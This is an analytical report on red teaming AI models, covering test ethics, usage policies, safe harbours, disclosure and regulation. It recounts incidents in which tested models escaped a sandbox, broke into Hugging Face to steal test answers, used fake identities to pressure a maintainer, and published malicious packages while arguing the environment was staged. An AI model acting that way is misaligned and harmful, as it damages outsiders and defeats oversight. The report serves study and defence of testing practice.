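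The narrow sense of "red teaming" shows more clearly what the testers did. It implies an attacker, a target and some way of deciding whether the attack worked, which also makes results easier to compare. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) concentrates on jailbreaking because the broad sense made its argument about comparing success rates hard to frame. But an organisation that funds only adversarial tests may miss accidental failures and may not learn what the model could do if an attack succeeded.

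Neither usage fits current practice perfectly. Inie and colleagues' definition allows for a broad range of purposes but limits red teaming to work done by hand. It would exclude OpenAI's automated searches for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, which used more than 700,000 hours of computing time and which most people in the field would call red teaming.

Writers can avoid much of this confusion by specifying what the testers measured. "Experts red teamed the model for biological risks" might mean that they tested its knowledge of biology or that they tried to get past its filters. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models' capabilities and safeguards separately, so a reader can see that a model has become more capable without assuming that it has also become easier to misuse.

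## When a test is ethically acceptable

Whether a test measures a capability or a safeguard doesn't settle whether anyone should run it. Some people think bypassing a safeguard is wrong in itself, while others think it is justified because attackers will try anyway. In July 2026, models undergoing capability tests attacked real organisations, which cast doubt on the view that capability testing is harmless because it bypasses no safeguards.

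### Defeating a protection meant for others

The argument against bypassing safeguards has three premises:

1. A developer puts a safeguard on a model to protect other people, such as the possible victims of a chemical weapon.
2. Anyone who bypasses the safeguard weakens that protection.
3. It is wrong to weaken a protection that other people depend on.

If all three are true, bypassing a safeguard is wrong even for someone who means no harm, because it puts the people the safeguard protects at risk without their consent.

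One objection is that a safeguard nobody has tested may not work. The business magazine Raconteur reports that AISI made 1.8 million attempts to break the safeguards of 22 models and get them to perform illicit tasks, and that every model was vulnerable. Without such tests, developers might have kept relying on safeguards that didn't work, because they can't fix weaknesses nobody has found. Anthropic credits AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, with work that "materially improved the security of our systems", though a company has reasons to be polite about government bodies it works with.

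A safeguard can still be useful even if it can be broken. If a specialist needs seven hours to defeat it, it still stops everyone who gives up after ten minutes. A careless tester therefore can't use the safeguard's weakness as an excuse.

Some bypasses also probably don't weaken the protection. When someone jailbreaks a chatbot on a company's servers, they get an answer in their own conversation, and the safeguard still works for everybody else. Other people lose protection only if the answer or the method spreads. Testers therefore have a strong reason to keep both from spreading, but a much weaker reason to avoid testing altogether.

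A developer can agree to an attack on its own system, but it can't agree on behalf of strangers to a test that might hurt them, so its permission alone doesn't make such a test acceptable. Similarly, a hospital can let an inspector test its fire doors, but it can't let the inspector leave them propped open overnight, because the doors protect the patients.

### Attackers will try anyway

The usual argument for bypassing safeguards also has three premises:

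1. Attackers will look for ways past a safeguard whether or not testers do.
2. If a tester finds a way first, the developer can repair it before attackers use it.
3. The test adds little to the danger that already exists.

A red-team test is justified by the repairs it leads to, so whether it is acceptable depends on what happens to the findings. The persistence of attackers isn't enough by itself to justify a test, just as the fact that burglars try doors doesn't entitle passers-by to try them.

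Suppose attackers would discover a jailbreak 100 days after a model's release and use it for 60 days before the developer noticed. A tester finds it on day 10, and a repair takes 30 days. If the tester reports it privately, the developer finishes the repair on day 40 and attackers never use it. If the tester posts it online on day 10, attackers have it for 30 days, and there may be many more attackers because they don't have to discover it themselves. If the tester tells only people who can't repair it, attackers still use it for 60 days, as they would have without the test.

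Publishing a method for bypassing safeguards can create a danger that did not exist before, because a specialist with good tools might find a method that no attacker would have found. Publicity can put pressure on a slow developer and prompt other companies to check their own systems, but much of that benefit comes from announcing that a flaw exists. Disclosure procedures let the tester hold back the method until the developer has repaired the flaw.

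The benefit also depends on whether someone can fix the flaw. The developer of an open-weight model can't fix copies that people have already downloaded. Testing such a model can still inform the decision whether to release the next one, but a published jailbreak may remain useful to attackers for as long as people run the old copies.

### When nothing is bypassed

The case for the innocence of capability testing is shorter:

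1. Adversarial testing is risky because it defeats safeguards.
2. A capability test defeats none, because the developer has agreed to remove any that would get in the way.
3. So a capability test is innocent.

Many tests can't hurt anyone, because the model only answers multiple-choice questions or solves abstract puzzles. But a test can itself cause harm when the model can act, for example by running programs or sending messages. This happened in the incidents of July 2026.

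### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to turn a known flaw in real software into a working attack. The models had reduced refusals and ran without the usual classifiers (OpenAI, 2026). They worked in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep their actions away from real systems. The sandbox had no direct internet access, only a connection to an internal service that supplied software packages.

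The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to reach the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have the answers to the test, and broke into its systems to get them. According to OpenAI's later technical report, the models ran code on 41 of the machines that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events.

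Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the intruder had affected its data. OpenAI did not connect the attack with its own test until 20 July.

The models attacked Hugging Face without being told to, while trying to score well on a test that included tasks they may have had no proper way to solve. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has solved. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that the models discussed on a message board they had improvised inside the package service. METR and Redwood Research, which sent three investigators to OpenAI's offices for six days without payment, describe a coordinated hack that lasted several days.

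OpenAI had earlier warnings. In May, models in training had used a different flaw in the same service to get online, and an internal team saw instances of unauthorized internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised them that they didn't need to stop it. A week later the models' activity crashed the service. OpenAI blocked the routes it had found and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July, and the next day the models began using another route. The staff had evidence of a serious problem, but the leaders responsible for incident response didn't grasp its significance. The same failure undermines the argument from attackers, because a finding helps only if it reaches someone who understands it and can act.

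In AISI's case, the models had no need to break out of a sandbox, so the case still shows that a test can do harm when nothing is bypassed. The incident in which models did break out doesn't show this if a sandbox counts as a safeguard, as a defender of capability testing could argue.

### AISI's test with open internet access

Between 25 and 28 July, models that AISI was testing also acted against real people and organisations. AISI was comparing two simulated networks by having seven models attack them in a total of 122 runs. It had intentionally given the models internet access and had arranged for the developers' cyber classifiers to be disabled.

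AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35. Most of the 19 actions came from a single sustained effort by one agent, so they weren't independent and are a poor basis for estimating how often such behaviour would occur elsewhere.

In the most serious case, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It created fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine and stopped all the runs within about an hour. AISI found no real-world harm, though it says harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

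The maintainer had become part of an experiment without agreeing to it. Anthropic and OpenAI had consented to the removal of their classifiers, but they couldn't consent for a volunteer who looks after someone else's software. A developer's permission doesn't extend to outsiders, even when, as here, the test defeats no safeguard.

OpenAI notes that the instructions listed the networks the models were allowed to attack and several systems that were off limits, but didn't cover use of the open internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within its scope. AISI doesn't consider this a full explanation, because agents sometimes behaved the same way when they had everything they needed.

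### Irregular's misconfiguration

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its records of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic's partner Irregular ran the test environment. The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the internet connected.

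In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, and reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran in the hour or so it was available. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it identified the company as real.

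Two of the three organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published its report. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January 2026, so the error had gone unnoticed for about six months. Irregular's chief executive said the company corrected the configuration the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*. OpenAI's models had also attacked a real website during Irregular's tests, for the same reason.

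Anthropic first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because Claude had repeatedly described what it saw as a simulation. It later revised this view and said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed. Mythos 5 had noted early on that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, then argued that the environment must be staged, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026. When researchers reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model usually continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

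*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that when AISI's researchers recreated their own incident in simulation, the model often attacked even in cases where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies.

Despite these findings, testers are still responsible for making a test safe. They run capability tests partly because they don't yet know what a model will do, so they can't count on its good behaviour to prevent harm. AISI (2026) now holds that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

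### Escape, permission and mistake

Only OpenAI's models had to get past a barrier to reach the internet, but press reports often described all of these events as escapes. Muncaster (2026), in *Anthropic Reveals Claude Escaped Testing, Breaching Three Companies*, wrote that Anthropic's models "broke free from the sandbox", although in the same sentence he attributed their internet access to a misunderstanding between the companies.

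| Test | How the models reached the internet | What the testers had intended | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ExploitGym | They exploited an unknown flaw | No internet access | The sandbox was weaker than the models' hacking ability |
| AISI's simulated networks | AISI had given them access | Access for downloading tools, but no action against outsiders | AISI allowed more access than the task required |
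| Irregular's exercises | Someone had left the connection open | No internet access | Nobody checked that the environment was sealed |

The distinction matters for assigning responsibility and preventing a repeat, though not to a company whose data a model has copied. A stronger sandbox would have helped OpenAI but not AISI, whose sandbox held and whose agents didn't try to break out. Irregular could have found its error by trying to reach a website from inside the test.

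AISI's case is therefore the clearest counterexample to the argument that capability testing is harmless. Containment makes a capability test safe, and a test can be unsafe even if it bypasses no safeguards.

A test on a harmless subject can still lead a model to act unsafely. In one of OpenAI's early warnings, a model had to complete an ordinary spreadsheet. The task needed files that the model couldn't reach, so it tried and failed to get online by exploiting the package service.

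### Why testers accepted the risk, and what they changed

The testers chose these conditions because a model tested without the internet access and tools that a real attacker has may score too low, and its developer may then release it with too little protection. The harm from that mistake could be far greater than the harm in July.

The reason for a test justifies only as much risk as the measurement requires. AISI gave models open internet access so that they could download tools, but a restricted connection might have been enough. It already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations. AISI acknowledges that it had accepted the risk for earlier, weaker models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

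AISI then paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that most testing had resumed by 1 October, with tighter controls on internet access and real-time monitoring of each run. Testers now have to justify internet access for each evaluation, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests.

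OpenAI withdrew ExploitGym, shut down the research model and removed the package service from its test environment. In later ExploitGym runs, it found that the models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they used the public ChatGPT's software and system prompt. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how often the public product would behave this way, but the comparison shows how much protection the testers had removed.

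Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the practices that Anthropic now asks outside organisations to follow when they test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. The sandbox has no internet access by default, and testers verify this before every evaluation. Before the test, they have the model try to break out under close supervision. They also confirm that the task can be solved by permitted means. During the test, a monitor ends any run that goes outside its scope. Prompts should give instructions rather than describe the environment. If someone has left a connection open, "You should not access the internet" still applies, but "You do not have internet access" is false and may lead the model to conclude that whatever it reaches is simulated.

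There is disagreement about how far such instructions can be trusted. In July Anthropic thought that a prompt with clear limits would probably have kept Claude off the internet. Its later experiments partly supported this: Opus 4.7 became much less likely to attack when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. But in AISI's test, the models went beyond the permitted networks even though the prompt had named them. The Australian government's guidance of November 2026, *Securing AI testing environments*, warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's own safeguards, and the AISI case supports that warning. The guidance recommends limiting the model's permissions, using credentials that testers can quickly revoke, and rehearsing an emergency shutdown.

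US agencies have issued similar advice. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, from setting technical controls before a test to informing the people affected after an incident. A developer that repeats the mistakes of July will find it harder to claim that the result was unforeseeable.

### The same words from three people

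Suppose three people send a model the same message, asking it to write a program that breaks into a common type of office router. One is a tester under contract to the model's developer, one is a curious user, and one plans to rob a business.

| | Contracted tester | Curious user | Would-be attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | The developer has agreed to the test and its limits | None | None |
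| Containment | The program runs only in an isolated laboratory | It probably stays on a home computer | None |
| Use of the output | A report to people who can repair the safeguard | Satisfying curiosity, or perhaps a post online | A break-in |
| Effect on third parties | None, if the laboratory is sealed | None, unless the program spreads | The business loses money or data |

Changing one entry can change whether a test is acceptable. If someone has connected the laboratory to the internet by mistake, the authorised tester may do more damage than the curious user. If the curious user posts the program on a forum, it may help many attackers. An attacker who loses interest harms nobody, even if the original plan was bad. Authorisation matters because it usually brings limits and someone to report to, but it can't make up for poor containment.

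Most of these differences lie outside the conversation, and some arise only after the model has answered. The model receives the same words from all three people. Any of them can add "I am only testing", so the statement is weak evidence of who is writing.

Bayes' rule shows how weak. The odds that the sender is a tester rather than an attacker, after the statement, are

odds before × P(statement | tester) / P(statement | attacker).

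Suppose 10 testers and 20 attackers send the same request, so the odds that a sender is a tester are 10 to 20. If 90% of testers and 60% of attackers say they are testing, the odds for a sender who says so are 9 to 12, and that sender is still more likely to be an attacker. Once attackers learn that the statement works, all of them will use it, and the odds will fall to 9 to 20, slightly worse than at the start. A credential that 90% of testers have but only 1% of attackers can obtain would raise the odds to 45 to 1. This is why access programmes verify people outside the conversation.

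Honest people can be refused help when a model can't tell who they are. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, recounts that Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the July attack with commercial models. This meant submitting real attack commands, which the providers' safeguards blocked because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that they ran themselves. The models that had attacked them were running with reduced safeguards. Willison concludes that restrictions like the providers' may be making people less safe. The case supports his conclusion for verified defenders, but it doesn't show that a model should believe everyone who claims to be one.

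Even a sincere tester can be wrong about whether something is only a test. Anthropic's testers told Claude in their prompts that it was in a simulation, and they believed it, but the companies Claude attacked were real. A model that treats "this is a test" as permission is dangerous because attackers can lie about testing and honest testers can be mistaken.

### The duty to testers

A test confined to the laboratory can also harm the people who run it. To find out whether a model will produce abuse, threats or encouragement to self-harm, someone has to ask for such material and read the replies. *When Testing AI Tests Us* treats the mental health of red teamers as a matter of workplace safety and compares their work with that of content moderators, actors and conflict photographers.

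Red teamers often have to write the request themselves, play the role of an abuser and keep going until the model complies, whereas moderators judge what other people have written. The better testers are at this, the more disturbing material they will probably read. Some may also feel responsible for that material, because it would not exist if they hadn't asked for it.

The organiser has a duty of care to testers because it sets the task, benefits from the results and knows more about the likely content than a new recruit. Consent means little if testers learn what the work involves only after starting. The organiser should describe the material beforehand and let people refuse particular subjects without losing the job. It should also limit how long anyone spends on the most disturbing material and pay for breaks and psychological support. Payment by the task discourages breaks because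 testers earn nothing while recovering. The duty extends to contractors and crowdworkers, who may not have access to the support a company gives its own staff.

Automation can reduce how much harmful text people have to read, but they still have to check the automated grader, and the outputs they check are often those it rated most harmful or hardest to judge. Organisers can reduce the reading further by not asking several people to reproduce a failure that one person has already documented well.

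### Findings that are dangerous to publish

Publishing a jailbreak does less harm after the developer has fixed it, but a capability finding may have no equivalent fix. If a test shows that a model can plan an attack on a power grid, the developer can restrict the model, but published details of the plan may still help readers carry out an attack without the model.

How dangerous a finding is depends on what the testers publish. ExploitGym, for example, reports that Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 120, which shows how capable the models are without giving anyone a working attack. An attacker could use such scores to choose a model, but that is seldom enough reason to hide them from defenders and governments. Describing the prompts and tools that produced the best result is riskier, because other people can use them to get the same performance. The model's actual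 output may be the most dangerous thing to publish, especially if it exploits a flaw that the software's maker has not yet fixed.

Unpublished material needs protection too. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face to obtain test solutions, and a collection of successful attacks would be at least as valuable to a criminal as those solutions were to the models. Testers should save only the dangerous output they need and keep it off systems their models can reach.

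Secrecy can also harm people. Anthropic began its review because OpenAI had published an account of the Hugging Face incident, and within a week Anthropic was warning organisations that didn't know a model had broken into their systems. OpenAI's first account prompted that review even though it left out most of the technical detail. OpenAI had also reported the flaw in the package service to the service's maker.

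Withholding details makes a finding harder to check, because outsiders have to trust a company's description of its own model. An honest first description can be wrong, as Anthropic's change of mind about its July incidents shows. One solution is to give independent investigators the full records in confidence. Anthropic agreed to let METR read transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and speak to employees, who may share confidential information. Anthropic also published the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident so that other researchers could examine its analysis, but in July it withheld the other transcripts to protect the organisations that Claude had attacked.

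## Rules on permission, legal protection and disclosure

Developers usually let anyone with an account test what a model can do on harmless tasks. Testing its safeguards nearly always requires separate permission, and anyone who does so without it may lose their account or, in principle, be sued.

### What the usage policies forbid

A usage policy sets the rules that everyone using a company's models must follow. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards". They allow "model evaluation and benchmarking", as long as nobody uses the results to train a competing model. A researcher can therefore measure how well an OpenAI model solves mathematics problems without asking permission, but needs the company's agreement before trying to jailbreak it.

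For some tests, it is unclear which of these rules applies. Running the XSTest benchmark, for example, doesn't bypass any safeguards, so it looks like benchmarking, but it is also a safety test that OpenAI may not have asked for. The policy doesn't define "unsolicited safety testing", so a cautious researcher would ask OpenAI first.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy* by ConductAtlas, which tracks such documents. The policy forbids people to bypass guardrails on purpose, for instance by jailbreaking or prompt injection, "without prior authorization from Anthropic". Its exemption for security research lets people use Claude to look for flaws in computer systems that they own or that the owner has authorised them to test. A security firm may therefore use Claude to probe a client's network, but the exemption doesn't let the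 firm attack Claude itself.

If Anthropic suspects a violation, it may warn the user or slow down, limit, suspend or close the account. Triggering a safeguard doesn't by itself count as a violation, for example when a classifier repeatedly flags a researcher's harmless biology questions. The policy prohibits opening a new account to get around a ban and using several accounts to avoid detection. Real attackers do both, so researchers need permission to imitate them if they want to measure how much account bans slow attackers down.

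OpenAI may likewise withdraw access or impose other penalties, and users can appeal. It is hard to tell how often either company penalises researchers. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts for July to December 2025, but that figure covers violations of every kind.

### Routes to permission

A contract with the developer can cover both capability and safeguard tests. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* describe internal and external red teaming for jailbreaks and for emergent capabilities, which are abilities that nobody specifically trained the model to have. A contract can also provide the access each test requires. Capability testers may get a model without safeguards, like the "railfree" GPT-5.6 Sol that METR received, while safeguard testers may get the finished product and a promise that they won't be banned. However, the evaluator then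 depends on the developer, which chooses whom to invite and may review the report before publication.

A bug bounty pays outsiders who report flaws under published rules. Most bounties began with ordinary security problems, such as a way into someone else's account. A bounty for safeguard failures pays for jailbreaks instead, usually on a narrow subject. Anthropic's exercise with ten forbidden questions about weapons offered up to $15,000. OpenAI's 2025 bounty for GPT-5 offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak to get answers to all ten of its questions on biology and chemistry. Participants had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Secrecy keeps the method away from attackers, but it may also keep it from other developers whose models have the same weakness. Bounties reveal little about capability, because participants earn nothing for getting a model to do its best work on a permitted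 task.

Verified-access programmes loosen some safeguards for people who show a legitimate need, mainly so that they can do their jobs. Anthropic runs a Cyber Verification Program and a Life Sciences Verification Program, and OpenAI's Daybreak does something similar for security professionals. These programmes also help with capability testing, because a verified biologist gets fewer refusals and can see more of what the model can do. They are a poor way to test safeguards, because a verified user faces weaker ones than the public does. Verification also doesn't authorise anyone to jailbreak the safeguards that remain.

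| Route | Kind of test it serves | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account | Capability, on tasks that safeguards don't block | No permission to bypass anything |
| Contract with the developer | Both | The developer chooses the evaluator and the terms |
| Bug bounty for jailbreaks | Safeguards | Narrow scope, and often secrecy |
| Verified access | Capability | The tester sees a different system from the public |

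Anyone can also download an open-weight model and run either kind of test privately, without risking the loss of an account, but the test won't cover a company's own filters.

### The case for a safe harbour

Apart from open-weight models, all of these routes leave the developer in control of who may test its safeguards. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, argue that developers should also protect testers they haven't chosen. A safe harbour is a promise not to punish or sue researchers who test in good faith and within stated rules. Their argument comes down to five premises:

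1. The public needs tests by people who are independent of the developer.
2. Developers' terms forbid much of this testing, and developers can enforce them by closing accounts or going to court.
3. The threat deters honest researchers.
4. Programmes that grant access to selected researchers don't fill the gap.
5. Developers can protect honest researchers without protecting people who misuse the models.

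If all five hold, developers should offer a safe harbour.

There is good evidence for the first premise. Outside researchers had already found serious weaknesses in released models, including safeguards that worked less well in languages with little training data. A company's staff may also be too few, or too alike, to anticipate how people around the world will use a product. An auditor picked by the company has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

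In the United States, people can be sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for accessing a computer without authorisation, and under section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act for getting round technical locks on copyrighted works. It is uncertain how far either law applies to jailbreaking a model, but when the *New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI accused the newspaper of hacking its model to build the case.

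The third premise has weaker support. Longpre et al. knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator copied protected work, and replacing such accounts can cost hundreds of dollars. Longpre et al. also describe colleagues who chose tamer subjects or shared their findings only with friends. But these reports come from informal conversations, and Longpre et al. acknowledge that their sample leaves out people who were deterred altogether. They also found that OpenAI often enforced its rules laxly. The evidence shows that the deterrent exists, but not how much research it prevents.

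Some applicants to access programmes reportedly heard nothing back, and people with contacts inside a company seemed to do better. This could reflect favouritism or a backlog of applications, and it is hard to tell which without knowing who applied and who was accepted.

The proposal has two parts, because a promise not to sue does little for researchers who have lost access to their accounts. Under a *legal* safe harbour, the company promises not to sue researchers who follow its rules for reporting flaws. Under a *technical* safe harbour, it makes reasonable efforts not to penalise their accounts, and reinstates any it suspended by mistake. In return, researchers must test only the systems covered, avoid disrupting the service, leave other people's data alone and promptly report what they find.

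### Would it shelter misuse?

One objection to the fifth premise is that an attacker could claim to be doing research, collect the forbidden answers and ask for protection if caught.

Longpre and colleagues have a good reply to the objection that a legal safe harbour could help people misuse models. The protection depends on what people did, and they have to be able to justify it afterwards. Somebody who got instructions for a weapon and never reported the flaw would have broken the rules and could still be sued. The safeguards also keep running, so the legal protection doesn't make any particular attempt to bypass them more likely to succeed.

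The technical safe harbour is harder to defend, because an account ban is a safeguard. In the earlier example, closing an account after ten failed attempts cut an attacker's chance of success from 76% to 13%. If claiming to be a researcher were enough to prevent a ban, attackers could make that claim and get the other 90 attempts. A review months later might identify them, but they would already have the answers.

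Longpre and colleagues offer two ways around this. First, a trusted third party, such as a university, could vet researchers in advance, issue them traceable access keys, and take responsibility for any misuse of those keys. The University of Michigan has played a similar role in giving researchers access to Meta's social media data. This keeps out unvetted attackers, but a company could still pick a few friendly partners and exclude its critics. Second, the company could suspend accounts as usual but give researchers a transparent appeal, ideally before independent reviewers. An appeal is safer where a single answer could do great harm because the ban still takes effect immediately, although honest researchers lose some time.

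A company's safe harbour protects testers only against civil claims by that company, and prosecutors don't have to honour it. The US Department of Justice said in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, but a test for hate speech or bias may not count as security research. In some countries it is a crime to knowingly generate certain images, even for a test, and only governments can change that.

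### Who has adopted one

By March 2024 several developers had safe harbours, but these covered conventional security research and generally excluded jailbreaks. Meta and Anthropic also reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues think the most important condition of a legal safe harbour is that the company doesn't have this power, because researchers can't rely on a promise that the company can interpret as it likes.

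OpenAI went furthest, extending its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" after reading an early draft of the proposal, though it remained unclear what these covered. Its 2026 ban on unsolicited safety testing adds to that uncertainty, since academic safety research is often unsolicited. Anthropic's rule on jailbreaking makes an exception for prior authorisation but not for good faith. Both companies still expect anyone without an invitation to ask first.

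### Reporting a jailbreak

Computer security has an established procedure for reporting flaws in products, called coordinated disclosure. The finder reports the flaw privately to the maker, which confirms and repairs it. The finder keeps the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, and may then publish them. Without a deadline, the maker could leave the flaw in place indefinitely. The Hacking Policy Council, an industry group that Longpre and colleagues quote, wants the same norms to apply eventually to flaws in how AI models behave.

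This procedure suits some failures of AI safeguards, such as the programming error that made a jailbreak look universal in Anthropic's exercise. Engineers can find such an error in the code, correct it and confirm that it is gone. Most jailbreaks differ from this kind of error in several ways.

A jailbreak may work on more than one company's models. Researchers showed in 2023 that attacks developed on open-weight models could also work on commercial chatbots, so a finder may not know everyone who is affected. Suppose company A needs 20 days to repair a weakness and company B needs 70. If the finder tells only A and publishes when A has finished, B's users are exposed for the 70 days B's repair takes. If the finder tells both at the start and publishes after 90 days, neither company's users are exposed. But telling more people makes a leak more likely, and waiting doesn't help with open-weight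 copies that people have already downloaded.

There may also be no complete fix. A developer can train the model to refuse more often or retrain a classifier on examples of the attack, but this makes the attack less likely to succeed without proving that a reworded version will fail. A broad fix may catch the variants but also block legitimate questions. "Fixed" therefore has to mean something like "below an agreed success rate, with an acceptable rate of wrongful refusals". It is much harder for a finder and a company to agree on whether a fix meets that standard than on whether a line of code has changed.

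Confirming a reported jailbreak can be difficult because a model may answer the same prompt differently each time. If a jailbreak works on 5% of attempts and the company tries it ten times, there is about a 60% chance (0.95^10) that it never works. The company would need 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. A report should therefore give the number of attempts and successes, the version of the model and the date. Without these, a company may reject a genuine flaw, or declare it repaired because the model happens to refuse several times in a row.

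These differences are a reason to adapt coordinated disclosure rather than abandon it. Finders could report to a neutral coordinator that passes the details to every affected developer, as coordination centres already do for software. The deadline could depend on the flaw's severity, which the Frontier Model Forum's proposed scale would help to judge. Publishing how often a flaw worked, but not the method, would help outsiders compare companies. CSET reports that participants in its workshop wanted more openness of this kind but accepted that companies have security reasons for withholding details.

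### What the European Union requires

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to evaluate them using state-of-the-art methods and to conduct and document adversarial testing to find and reduce systemic risks. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model whose training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The technical documentation must describe "internal and/or external adversarial testing (e.g. red teaming)", according to the text quoted by Longpre and colleagues.

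The phrase "adversarial testing" can be as ambiguous as "red teaming". The Code of Practice, which the EU published in July 2025, largely resolves this. Developers can sign it voluntarily as a way of showing that they meet the Act's requirements. Its chapter on safety and security treats the following separately:

- **Elicitation.** Developers have to try hard enough to avoid under-elicitation, including when a model might be sandbagging, and to match what the people likely to misuse the model could achieve.
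- **Mitigations.** They have to test how well the safeguards work and whether people can get round them.
- **External evaluators.** Qualified independent evaluators have to test the model too, unless it is no riskier than a model already shown to be acceptable, or the developer has looked for suitable evaluators and found none.

Under the Code, developers are also to give outside evaluators free access for testing after release, including access to the version with the fewest safeguards. They are not to retaliate against evaluators who test and publish responsibly. This resembles the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed, but goes further by including access to that version. It covers only evaluators whom the developer has accepted under its own published criteria, so it doesn't protect everyone who tests in good faith.

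The duties in Article 55 have applied since August 2025, and the Act's timetable allowed the European Commission to enforce them with fines from August 2026. A company can decline to sign the Code, as Meta did in 2025, but it still has to comply with the Act by other means. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company's practices match the Code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. OpenAI also keeps its older Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the law.

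### The voluntary approach in the United States

Federal policy in the United States relies on agreements with AI companies. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models for up to 30 days before release. The framework would not give other outside testers a new way to get permission.

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed a second agreement, a White House accord. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that the companies agreed to set up "robust internal controls", have an independent external auditor check whether the controls work, and form a board committee to consider the auditors' reports. President Trump called the accord "morally binding". According to its text, Congress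 might later turn these steps into law, but Duball writes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the country is staying with self-regulation for now.

The companies in the accord have now agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December and have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

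| | EU AI Act and Code | June 2026 framework | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force | The Act is law; the Code is voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Who tests or checks | The developer and, under the Code, independent evaluators | The US government | An auditor hired by the company |
| What they examine | Under the Code, both capabilities and safeguards | Models before release | Whether the company's controls work |

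An audit of controls can be rigorous without testing the model again. An auditor might confirm that a company ran every jailbreak test its rules require, but not check whether the tests were any good. How much the accord achieves will depend on the standards due in January and on what the auditors are allowed to see.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Rules about outside testers also have to cover the employees who deal with them. A contract may entitle an evaluator to information, but an employee still has to decide, often quickly, whether the contract covers a particular detail. In October 2026 a dispute over such decisions became public after OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, three members of its safety staff.

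Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR during METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Balesni had also worked on OpenAI's side of it. In *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, Forlini (2026) reports that each of the three gave a different account of why they were fired. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company's reason was her access to an executive's email. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

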